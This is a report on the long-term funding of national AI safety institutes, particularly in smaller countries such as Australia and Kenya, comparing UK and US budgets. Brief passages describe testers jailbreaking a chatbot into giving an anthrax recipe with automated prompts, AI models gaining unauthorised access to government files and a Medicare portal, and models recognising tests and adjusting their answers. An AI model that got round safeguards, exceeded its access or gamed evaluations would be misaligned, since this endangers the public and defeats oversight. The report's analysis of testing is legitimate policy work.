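# How national AI safety institutes are funded over the long term, especially in smaller countries

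## What AI safety institutes do and how governments pay for them

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and advises the government on what it finds. The UK set up the first in November 2023, and within a year the US, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and the European Union had created or announced similar bodies. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institutes mainly study frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They deal mostly with frontier developers, the few companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

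Most institutes started quickly and on short budgets, and governments have since given them more to do. Whether a government can keep funding an institute for a decade depends on what the institute does, what that work costs and how it is paid for. Countries with modest budgets also have little leverage over the companies whose models they want to test.

### What an institute is, and what it is not

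*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes shared three traits. They were technical bodies inside government, they had no regulatory powers, and their mandate (the tasks their governments had assigned them) covered the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy as a whole.

That last trait separates an institute from a regulator, which can demand information, forbid a product or fine a company. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) specifies that the institute will not declare any system safe and will not be responsible for decisions to release one. Many regulators recover their costs from the firms they license, but an institute issues no licences, so it lacks this income and depends on its ministry. The EU's AI Office is the exception because it enforces the EU's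 AI Act. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) notes that the office can request information from model providers and apply sanctions. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the European think tank CFG, denies that the AI Office is a safety institute.

A standards body brings companies, officials and experts together to agree on written specifications, while an AI safety institute supplies tests and measurements that those specifications can draw on. The two roles overlap in practice. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and Araujo and colleagues recorded complaints that institutes duplicate the work of existing standards organisations.

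An AI safety institute answers questions that its government needs answered and can use classified knowledge to do so, whereas university laboratories choose their own questions and live largely on grants. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations bearing on national security, because of this access to classified knowledge. Government status probably also helps when an institute asks a company for early access to a model, though Araujo and colleagues called this likely and did not demonstrate it. An institute can still be part of a university, as Singapore's is at Nanyang Technological University, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

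### How the institutes arose

The British institute grew out of a taskforce on advanced models that the government announced in April 2023. The UK turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the first global AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park. The US announced its own institute at the same summit, and Japan followed in February 2024. Singapore gave the role of safety institute to its Digital Trust Centre, which had existed since 2022, and the EU gave it to the AI Office.

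At a second summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which set out a shared ambition to build an international network of AI safety institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Before the network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November, Germany and Italy dropped off the list of members and Kenya joined. CSIS noted at the time that neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would found an institute. Australia has since founded one, and in May 2026 it signed an agreement with the UK's institute to share findings and exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

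In a review of its first year, the British AI Safety Institute wrote that there had been "no playbook" for what such a body should be. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit, eWeek reported. An institute's tasks will therefore probably change over the course of a ten-year budget.

### The main tasks and what each one uses up

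CSIS counted nine functions in network members' public statements. For costing, these fall into six kinds of work: evaluation, research, standards, advice, incident response and grants to others.

Most institutes' work centres on evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The UK's founding paper named four areas for early tests: capabilities that could help an attacker, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and behaviour that could lead to loss of human control. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times piece in The Indian Express, shows how much work such testing can take. Four specialists asked a chatbot for instructions to make anthrax. When it refused, they ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same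 team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

This kind of work requires specialist staff, computing, secure rooms and networks, and access to the model. Institutes compete for staff with far richer companies, and the British institute opened a San Francisco office partly to be near them. The rooms and networks must be secure because a working recipe for a pathogen is itself dangerous. Access to the model can be black-box, where testers send questions and read the answers, or white-box, where they can inspect the model's internal workings. Variengien and Martinet also distinguished between access before and after the developer has tuned the model, and expected that a thorough evaluation may require more than the query access companies had volunteered.

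Research into the underlying science, such as better tests or safeguards, requires staff and computing power. Institutes can do this research on models that anyone may download, so it depends less on developers' cooperation. The British institute received priority access to the country's public AI computing resource, including the Isambard-AI cluster in Bristol, so it did not have to buy its own supercomputer.

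Setting standards and giving advice cost less because they require experienced people, travel and committee time, but very little computing. Japan built its institute around this work. It planned to use evaluations and research from partner institutes and stated that it would not do research and development itself. This keeps the budget small but leaves Japan dependent on other countries to run the tests and share the results. Ministers also need advice in terms they can use, so an institute needs some staff who understand both the models and the government.

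Incident response is the least settled of the six. The Seoul signatories listed monitoring AI harms and safety incidents among the steps they might take together, but didn't say who would do it. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. To investigate such a case, an institute needs people on call, a secure line to the developer and enough access to reproduce what the model did. Because incidents are unpredictable, the institute must also budget for some staff time to be held in reserve.

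Grants to outside researchers require money and a small team to select and monitor the projects. An institute with few specialists can use grants to buy expertise, provided someone on its staff can judge the proposals.

### Fixed costs and costs per model

Some of these expenses are nearly the same for large and small countries. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen costs as much to design in Singapore as in Washington, because the model is the same in both places. An institute of any size also needs a secure network, a director, a lawyer who can negotiate access agreements, and at least one or two experts in each field of risk. Shared tools reduce these costs somewhat. The British institute has published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and Singapore has a comparable toolkit, Project Moonshot.

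Other costs grow with the number of models tested. Each new model requires computing time, hours of testing by experts and a written report, and each substantial update may require much of that again. Developers, not institutes, decide how often new models are released. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the two companies released at least four models between them in September 2026, three of them on a single day.

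In a hypothetical country, Norland, the AI safety institute has fixed costs of 6 million crowns a year and spends another half a million on each model it tests. Testing two models a year costs 7 million in total, or 3.5 million per model, while testing twelve costs 12 million, or 1 million per model. A small institute that tests few models therefore spends a lot on each one. Budget cuts fall first on testing, because the institute can't exist without its director, network and core experts. Only a few costs depend on the country itself, such as those of testing in local languages or advising its hospitals and banks.

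### How public money reaches an institute

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of how countries govern advanced AI, scores them separately on whether they have a national research institution and whether they have dedicated government funding. This makes sense because a government can found an institute well before it has secured the money to run it.

Funding usually begins with an announcement, which is not legally binding. On 24 October 2026, for example, the British government announced a further £120 million for its institute, four days before the budget statement, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In the US, an authorisation law then permits spending up to a stated amount, and a separate appropriation law provides the money, normally for one year. In October 2024, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon signed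 a letter asking Congress to authorise the American institute, which would have given it a firmer legal footing but would still have left it needing an appropriation. Britain and some other parliamentary systems instead use a multi-year settlement, in which the finance ministry plans each department's budget for several years. Parliament still votes the funds annually, and a later government can reopen the plan.

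The money then goes to a department, where the institute competes with other programmes for a share. A reorganisation can change who decides that share. In July 2026, the British prime minister broke up the parent department of the UK's institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, as set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The last stage is spending, which often falls short of the allocation because specialists take months to recruit and vet, and many treasuries reclaim money left unspent at the end of the year. If the funding has an end date and nobody has agreed on what will replace it, the institute faces a funding cliff.

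Suppose now that Norland's government announces "50 million crowns for an AI safety institute". The sum could mean any of the following.

| What the 50 million is | New cash in year three |
|---|---|
| A total for five years, spread evenly | 10 million |
| A one-off grant for setting up, to be spent in two years | Nothing |
| A yearly ceiling in law, under which parliament provides 8 million | 8 million |
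| A five-year total, of which 30 million comes from programmes the ministry already runs | 4 million |
| A five-year total, half of it in computing credits from companies | 5 million |

After fixed costs of 6 million, the evenly spread total would pay for tests of eight models in year three, and the appropriation of 8 million would pay for tests of four. In the other cases, the new cash would not cover the fixed costs.

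All of these have rough counterparts in real budgets. CFG describes Canada's C$50 million as a five-year sum, although CSIS, writing the same autumn, found no stated period. Singapore's S$50 million was a set-up grant from 2022, and CFG could not establish how much of it remained. The White House requested an extra $47.7 million for the American institute and related AI work in fiscal year 2025, when the institute had about $10 million. The EU drew the AI Office's initial €46.5 million from existing budgets. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives a mixed sum for a new British body separate from the institute. Of "up to £300mn", the government provides £100 million, and the rest consists of credits, model access and technical support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Tables that rank institutes by headline sums mix these different kinds of figure.

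A few terms describe where the money comes from and what it may pay for:

- Core funding pays for an institute's general running.
- Project funding pays for a defined piece of work and ends with it.
- A levy is a compulsory charge on a class of companies that pays for the body overseeing them.
- A donation is money that a company, foundation or individual gives voluntarily.
- A contribution in kind is help in some form other than money, such as computing credits, model access or seconded staff.
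- An assessed contribution is a compulsory payment that each member of an international body owes under a formula.

Fixed costs call for core funding, because the director and the secure network cost the same in the months between two projects.

### What counts as a smaller country

In this report, a smaller country is one with a small or mid-sized economy and little leverage over frontier developers, such as Australia, Canada, Singapore or Kenya. Population alone is a poor guide. Kenya has many times as many people as Singapore but a much smaller economy, and neither can compel an American company to hand over an unreleased model. Leverage comes mainly from having the companies on one's own territory, as the US does, or from having a market and laws that developers have to take into account, as the EU does to a large extent.

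Britain's experience in 2026 shows that funding without leverage does not guarantee a safety institute access to models. Its institute is the best funded of its kind, and in April it was the only government body outside the US with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. In June the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's most capable models, and the company switched the models off for everyone, as iTnews reported in *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. In September Anthropic gave no organisation outside the US access to Mythos 5.1. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them.

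The institute had regained at least some access by October, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That access rests on voluntary agreements, and Narayan conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A smaller country has less to offer in such a negotiation than Britain. It can budget for staff, computing and secure rooms, but it may still have to wait for a model's public release before testing it.

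## Why a government should pay, and whether a small one should

The usual argument for public funding is that testing a model benefits people who don't pay for the tests. If a tester discovers that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, the discovery can protect many people who never use the model. Companies therefore have too little reason to look for such dangers or to publish what they find, and a government that wants to check their claims needs its own experts. These are fairly good reasons for some government to pay, but they don't show that a small country should, since it could read results from London or Washington for free.

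### Whether test results are a public good

In economics, a public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop people who haven't paid from benefiting. Street lighting is the textbook example. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a working paper on the economics of AI testing, argues that a well-designed benchmark (a standard set of questions for comparing models) meets both conditions once it becomes a public standard.

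An institute's published results are public goods for the same reasons, but its confidential work fits the definition less neatly. A secret report to ministers is still non-rival, since the Australian government loses nothing if the Canadian government reads it too. But the government can exclude outsiders, which makes the report a club good. Sharing test questions widely makes them less useful, because if they leak into a model's training data, the model can learn the answers and the test no longer measures what it was meant to. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommended that evaluators publish their procedures but protect the questions still in use.

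A confidential evaluation is still a public good to the extent that the developer acts on it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed by the release. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google policy fellow, described the case in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The fixes made people in every country a little safer, while the technical details could stay secret. Countries that don't pay for such an evaluation benefit from the fixes, but they don't see the report or learn about any weaknesses left unfixed.

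### Why companies may test too little

In Esposito and Zhang's model, the producer of a benchmark stops spending on it when another dollar would bring the producer less than a dollar of benefit. Society gains more from that dollar than the producer does, so the producer stops too early. Suppose another A$1 million of testing would prevent A$3 million of harm, and a developer would capture a quarter of that gain. The developer would not spend A$1 million to gain A$750,000, although the public would have been A$2 million better off.

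The two economists' proof assumes that the producer captures only part of the benefit. They do not measure this, but there are good reasons to believe it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) adds that companies will under-invest if buyers cannot find out how safe a product is. Competition may make this worse. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which applies the argument to training data that makes models safer, says that developers who spend longer collecting such data are plausibly less competitive, but that this depends on how customers respond to safety.

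Developers test their own models, and none of these works measures how far that testing falls short. The better-founded complaint may be about which results the public sees. A company whose scores affect its sales or its treatment by regulators has reason to favour tests on which its model does well, and Esposito and Zhang note that it can do this by influencing which questions a benchmark includes. More spending by companies would not fix this, because the missing tests are those run by people with no stake in the result.

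A market failure does not automatically call for a public institute either. *The Role of Cooperation* lists product liability law and safety regulation as the usual remedies, and both put the cost on the companies. But both still require someone who can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Australia plans to combine regulation with a public institute. In November 2026 its government announced a regulator that can penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models, and assigned the checks to the AI Safety Institute, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

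### Why a state needs its own experts

Governments buy AI as well as oversee it. The Australian Public Service increasingly uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) concluded that the public cannot reliably depend on OpenAI's own safety policy to avoid harm. A department that cannot read such a policy critically, or test the product, has to rely on the supplier's claims.

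The people who can do this are scarce. Esposito and Zhang studied pay for more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that hires experts to train and evaluate AI. On average, they earned 15 to 25 per cent more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. Responding to the November plans, the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The platform's pay fits that complaint, though it is only a rough guide to public-sector hiring.

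Tests also become less useful as models improve. The models answer the easier questions correctly, so only new, harder questions can distinguish the best ones. A government therefore has to keep paying for testing capacity. How much capacity it needs depends on whether it writes its own tests, since understanding another country's tests takes far fewer experts.

### The reasons ministers give

Ministers rarely speak of public goods. They offer four other justifications, which call for institutes of different sizes and kinds.

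National security is now the leading reason for funding an institute in Britain. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the Chancellor, John Healey, called it the "first duty of any government" when he presented the 2026 Budget, and announced more money for the institute. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain needed the means "to protect its people and shape its own future", according to The Straits Times. This reason probably protects funding in a tight budget better than the others do. It also pushes an institute to keep more of its work secret, which leaves less for other countries to read.

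Australian ministers have put more weight on public trust. Ayres and Charlton (2025), in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, promised that the institute's transparency would strengthen public confidence in AI and in the bodies that govern it. A year later the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "social licence is absolutely critical", meaning roughly that the industry needs the public's consent (quoted in The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). The reasoning is that people who trust AI will use it, which will raise living standards. Neither statement included evidence that an institute makes people more trusting. If it does, the institute presumably has to publish much of its work, since most people can't read classified reports.

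The economic justification overlaps with this but also covers industry and investment. Before the Budget, the British government argued that the country would realise AI's economic opportunities only if its infrastructure, services and businesses could withstand the threats. Canada placed its institute within a national strategy concerned partly with commercialisation, according to *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, a 2024 comparison by the London think tank OMFIF.

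The fourth reason is to gain a seat in international talks. Ayres (2025), in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, said the new body would help Australia lead in "developing global norms", and his colleague Andrew Charlton presented it as fulfilling a promise made at the Seoul summit. A seat may be the cheapest of the four benefits to obtain. Kenya joined the international network without first committing to an institute. Influence there will probably cost more, since the other members have to find the country's work useful.

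When asked about the budget, Ayres said the institute would be "funded to do its job properly". The government then provided A$30 million over four years.

### Kate Chaney's A$100 million

Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's parliament, thinks that sum is far too small. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an article for the online journal Pearls and Irritations, Chaney (2026) proposed up to A$100 million a year, about 13 times the present average of A$7.5 million. She called this a rounding error in a federal budget of A$735 billion. A$100 million is about 0.014 per cent of that budget, but finance ministers turn down many proposals that are just as small.

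She mainly compared Australia's institute with Britain's, which receives 16 times as much funding and, she argued, gets early access to new models as a result. The multiple is about right. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, put the British allocation in 2025 at around A$460 million, which is 15 times Australia's A$30 million. Mint's *AI oversight* gave the British institute's annual budget as about £66 million, or 17 times Australia's yearly average at the same exchange rate.

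It is harder to show that the money bought the access. In an interview for the CEPA article, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, credited its success to early political will, freedom to operate and talented staff as well as funding. Mint put the American institute's budget at only US$10 million a year, yet Washington has more leverage over developers than London does. Britain, despite its larger budget, did not get access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, five months after Chaney wrote. Australia's AI Safety Institute already works with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding, although its website does not specify what access these provide. Singapore and Canada each spend the equivalent of A$10 million or A$11 million a year and were not given Mythos to test in April either. A small budget was apparently not enough to secure access, but these cases do not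 show that A$100 million would be.

Chaney also cited estimates that AI could add up to A$115 billion a year to Australia's economy by 2030. An institute costing A$100 million would need to bring about less than a tenth of one per cent of that to pay for itself. But most of the A$115 billion would presumably arrive with a small institute or with none, so the economic case for a larger one depends on how much more it would add, which Chaney did not estimate.

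Chaney makes two further claims about what would produce the gain. The first is that firms doing testing, validation and compliance work cluster where institutions are strong. The evidence for this is thin and mixed. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, has its headquarters in London, but the evaluator METR is in Berkeley, close to the developers. The second is that a government without technical advice may regulate too heavily out of caution. That is plausible, but Australia turned to mandatory rules in November 2026 after an OpenAI model breached a Medicare data portal, and better advice might equally have led to rules sooner. Together, Chaney's points make a reasonable case for spending more than A$7.5 million a year, but they don't establish that A$100 million is the right amount.

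### Whether a small country can rely on others

A finance ministry in Australia or Kenya could accept everything so far and still refuse to pay for an institute, because for a few salaries it could have staff read what Britain already publishes. Britain releases its testing software and many of its findings, and it published an evaluation of Mythos within a week of getting access. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from Britain's institute and that Britain would publish its best practice in evaluating models.

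Suppose that five equal countries would each gain 4 from a published test that costs 10. The test is worth 20 to them together, but any country that paid for it alone would lose 6, so none does. If all five share the cost equally, each pays 2 and comes out 2 ahead. But a country that let the others pay would come out 4 ahead.

| Countries sharing the cost | Each pays | Net gain for a payer | Net gain for a non-payer |
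|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 4 |

When four or five countries share the cost of the test, any one of them can gain by leaving, provided the others keep paying. A country in a group of three has no such incentive, because the remaining two would have to pay more than the test was worth to them and would stop.

The result changes if one country gains 12, perhaps because it has more to lose or wants to lead the field. It pays the full 10 for a net gain of 2, and the other four gain 4 each without paying. This looks like Britain's position in AI testing. It is sensible for a small country to free-ride on tests that Britain would run anyway, and an extra A$8 million spent repeating them would be largely wasted.

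Small countries can free-ride only on tests that the large country would run for its own benefit. Suppose a second test also costs 10 but is worth 8 to the large country and 4 to each of the four small ones. It is worth 24 in all, but no country will run it alone. If the small countries together contributed slightly more than 2, the large country would run it.

Relying on other countries is also risky because they may change their minds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which describes the incentive to free-ride on other countries' safety spending, also warns that cooperation on AI takes years while governments change much faster. It cites a 2023 American order that required developers to share safety details with the government and lapsed after a change of administration. The US has since withdrawn from joint testing commitments, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).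 Since June 2026 the US has also run a classified testing process whose results other governments may never see. A country that relies on Britain is also exposed to American decisions, which reduced Britain's own access in 2026.

### What other countries will not supply

Britain and the US are unlikely to run tests that are of little use to them. Tests in other countries' local languages are the clearest example. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an institute for the whole continent that would test models developed in Africa, study risks specific to the region and build its own tools for detecting them, all of which Britain has little reason to do. The paper also proposes that the institute obtain advanced computing to evaluate frontier models, but the case for this is weaker because it overlaps more with what larger institutes already do. The need for local-language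 tests is a stronger argument for funding an institute in Kenya than in Australia, where most public services operate in English.

Hospitals and welfare agencies use products built on a model, with their own instructions and connections to records, rather than the model in the form a safety institute tested. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* recounts a 2024 warning from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that small changes to such a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably. A good test result in London therefore may not hold for a Kenyan tax service or an Australian benefits portal. Somebody has to test those systems where they operate, and foreign institutes don't have the access or much reason to try.

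A country also needs someone to receive confidential warnings. Variengien and Martinet, in *AI Safety Institutes*, noted that findings about models can be both commercially sensitive and relevant to national security, so countries want assurance that a partner will handle them securely. An institute that learns of a serious flaw will probably first tell the partners who can understand it and keep it secret. Bradley attributed Britain's close partnership with the US in this field to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group that also includes Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Singapore and Kenya would have to build that trust in other ways. Having someone to receive warnings is a modest requirement, but Australia did not meet it when OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day.

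For a small country, these arguments support funding a team that can interpret foreign results, test local systems and handle secret warnings. Variengien and Martinet suggested that countries might also divide the testing by region or subject, which would give such a team something to offer in return for foreign results.

### A break-even sum

A government can estimate what share of AI losses an institute must prevent to break even by dividing the institute's yearly cost by the losses it expects from AI each year. Expected losses are the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If a country expects A$200 million a year in routine fraud and disruption, and faces a 2 per cent chance each year of a A$10 billion disaster, its expected losses are A$400 million a year. An institute costing A$8 million a year, slightly more than Australia's, breaks even if it cuts those losses by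 2 per cent.

| Expected annual losses | Cut needed at A$8 million a year | Cut needed at A$100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| A$100 million | 8% | 100% |
| A$400 million | 2% | 25% |
| A$2 billion | 0.4% | 5% |
| A$5 billion | 0.16% | 2% |

The loss figures are invented, and a real estimate of the rare disaster could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation still shows what each side would have to believe. If the spending cuts losses from AI by 2 per cent, the country's expected losses must be at least A$5 billion a year for avoided losses alone to justify spending A$100 million a year.

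Only the reduction in losses that the institute itself causes should count. If officials could cut losses by 1.5 per cent just by reading British reports, an A$8 million institute would have to raise the total reduction to 3.5 per cent. Its warnings also have to be acted on by others, such as hospitals, banks or ministries, to reduce losses at all.

### Other uses for the money

Existing cyber agencies are the most obvious competitors for the money. When Australia announced its new rules, the defence minister, Richard Marles, described the country's cyber agencies as "among the best in the world". The British Budget that increased the institute's funding set aside more than that increase for cyber defences (£154 million), plus £40 million for a unit to respond to rogue AI agents. If the main danger is hacking, a small country may well benefit more from repairing its systems faster than from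 another evaluation of the model used to attack them. Cyber agencies are less able to judge biological risks or a chatbot's effects on its users. Australia's institute partly avoids the competition by working with the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency.

Governments could also hire private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. This would avoid many of the fixed costs of a permanent institute and suits a country that needs two or three tests a year. But Esposito and Zhang observed that most producers of leading benchmarks have some tie to the developers they assess, through employment, funding or access. A government would also still need people who could specify the work and judge its quality, and it might not want to share classified information with a contractor.

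A broader objection comes from Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, which argued in January 2026 that countries other than the US and China cannot steer the development of frontier models and should instead prepare for the consequences, with defences against misuse and plans for the economic shock. Britain's loss of access later that year supports his view that such countries have little leverage, though the repairs to GPT-5 show that an outside government can sometimes change a model before its release. His argument weakens the case for an institute meant to influence developers. It is a much weaker objection to one that helps hospitals and ministries choose their defences, because hospitals and ministries need to know what the models can do.

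The doubts about evaluation are harder to answer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that frontier models can recognise tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy and adjust their answers. It adds that a test can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot prove that none exists. The Ada Lovelace researchers also found common testing methods easy to game. Testing is still useful, as the dozen weaknesses found in GPT-5 show, but these limits mean that a clean result deserves little weight. That is a problem for ministers who justify an institute by the confidence it will give the public.

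## What makes a public funding commitment last

An institute can do little with money that may stop next year, because specialists take months to hire and developers are probably more willing to share secrets with people they have dealt with before. A funding commitment is durable if it would still pay for the same amount of work several years later, after the ministers who made it have left office.

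Four arrangements can help a public funding commitment last. A settlement covering several years means the institute does not have to compete for money every year. A law establishing the institute stops a minister from abolishing it without a vote. A named line in the budget makes it harder for the parent department to spend the money on something else. Support from more than one party matters most after an election.

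Britain has a four-year plan for its institute but has not passed a law on it. The US funds its institute one year at a time, and Congress is considering a law.

### Britain's four-year plan

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government started the taskforce that became the institute with £100 million in 2023. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In June 2025 the British Treasury gave it £240 million in its multi-year Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

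That October its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), put the institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The £240 million therefore meant a yearly budget 9 per cent below the 2025/26 level. According to a footnote, the money reflects planned activity "to maintain current operations".

DSIT's table covers nine organisations and programmes, and only the institute has the same figure in all four years. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs risky research, rises from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. The National Measurement System, which does technical measurement as the institute does, rises from £130 million to £145 million, or about 2.8 per cent a year. The department expected its total research budget to grow faster than inflation,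 so a general shortage of money does not explain the institute's flat funding.

DSIT also described the plan's yearly figures as a guide and reserved the right to move money away from programmes that underspend or fail to deliver. If an institute is slow to recruit, every unfilled post gives the department a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

### How inflation erodes a flat budget

If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what £56.5 million (£60 million ÷ 1.02³) bought three years earlier. Over the four years of the plan, the institute would lose about £7 million in purchasing power. Its costs will probably rise faster than general prices because it competes with AI companies for staff. If its costs rise by 4 per cent a year, the final £60 million will be worth £53.3 million, and if they rise by 8 per cent, it will be worth £47.6 million.

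An institute the size of Britain's can absorb the milder of these losses, but a small one has more trouble because fixed costs take up most of its budget. Norland's hypothetical institute, with fixed costs of 6 million crowns, can test two models a year on a budget of 7 million. After three years of 2 per cent inflation, its fixed costs have grown to 6.37 million and each test costs 0.53 million. The same budget leaves 0.63 million for testing, enough for 1.2 tests, so a 6 per cent rise in prices has cut testing by 40 per cent. With a budget of 12 million, testing would have fallen by only 12 per cent, from twelve models to between ten and eleven.

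If a small institute's four-year settlement is not adjusted for inflation, rising prices gradually force it to cut the one activity that can shrink. Norland could prevent this by linking the budget to prices, which would cost an extra 0.43 million in the third year. Finance ministries dislike such promises because they leave less room for later cuts.

### The extra £120 million

Britain's plan held for about a year before the government added £120 million in October 2026, half the institute's planned four-year total. The announcement, as reported by The Straits Times, gave no period for the extra money. The table shows how annual funding would vary with the period if the government spread the sum evenly on top of the planned £60 million a year.

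| Years covered | Extra per year | Yearly budget | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027/28 | £120 million | £180 million | Back to £60 million in April 2028 |
| 2027/28 and 2028/29 | £60 million | £120 million | Back to £60 million in April 2029 |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40 million | £100 million | The plan itself ends in March 2030 |

The same headline sum could pay for a larger institute or a brief burst of purchases, depending on how many years it covers. If the money were spread over three years, the institute could offer new staff contracts of reasonable length. If it all had to be spent in one year, the institute would have to triple its spending and then cut back, so most of the money would have to go on equipment, computing and outside contracts.

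### An institute without a law

The British institute has no founding statute. Civil Service World described it in 2025 as a directorate of DSIT, meaning a division that has no legal existence separate from the ministry. Ministers can therefore reshape it by administrative decision, as they did when they renamed it in 2025 and moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026.

Neither change appears to have reduced the institute's funding, and its largest announced increase came three months after the move. So funding can survive for a few years without a founding law, at least while ministers value the work. The lack of a law would matter more if a government wanted to close the institute, because ministers could do so without asking Parliament to repeal anything. They could also let it shrink by leaving posts unfilled, though a founding law might not prevent that either.

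### The American institute's yearly money

CAISI is funded from the budget of its parent agency, NIST. For fiscal 2026, which began on 1 October 2025, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion and set out how to divide it in an explanatory statement attached to the appropriations act. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as reserving "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research, of which "up to" $10 million was for work through CAISI.

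NIST had to spend at least $55 million on AI research, of which at most $10 million could go to CAISI. It could therefore have complied by spending $4 million on CAISI and $51 million on its other AI work. CAISI actually received $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Congress did add some protection by directing agencies to follow the explanatory statement. It also barred them from cutting more than 5 per cent of the staff or funding behind a programme without congressional approval, as MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reported. But supporters have to win such conditions again in each year's funding act.

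The money also came late. President Trump signed the act on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year it funded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). A director who wanted to create a post in October could not be sure of the money until late January.

For fiscal 2027 the president asked Congress for $16.053 million more for CAISI, which would bring its budget to $27 million and add 34 AI posts, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a budget hearing. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a rise from $11 million to $28 million. The difference probably comes from rounding and from counting a $0.9 million adjustment twice, since $10 million plus the adjustment and the new money comes to about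 $27 million.

The same request would cut NIST's total budget by 54 per cent, or by 28 per cent excluding projects that individual members of Congress had added. The administration thus favoured CAISI within an agency it wanted to shrink. This may put CAISI in a difficult position, because it relies on NIST for buildings, administration and expertise in related fields.

Congress has not settled CAISI's funding. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) provides $1 billion for NIST's research account, but its paragraphs on NIST include no specific amount for CAISI. Of the $1 billion, $274.6 million goes to members' local projects. That leaves $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories, 14 per cent less than in fiscal 2026, and any increase for CAISI would have to come out of that amount.

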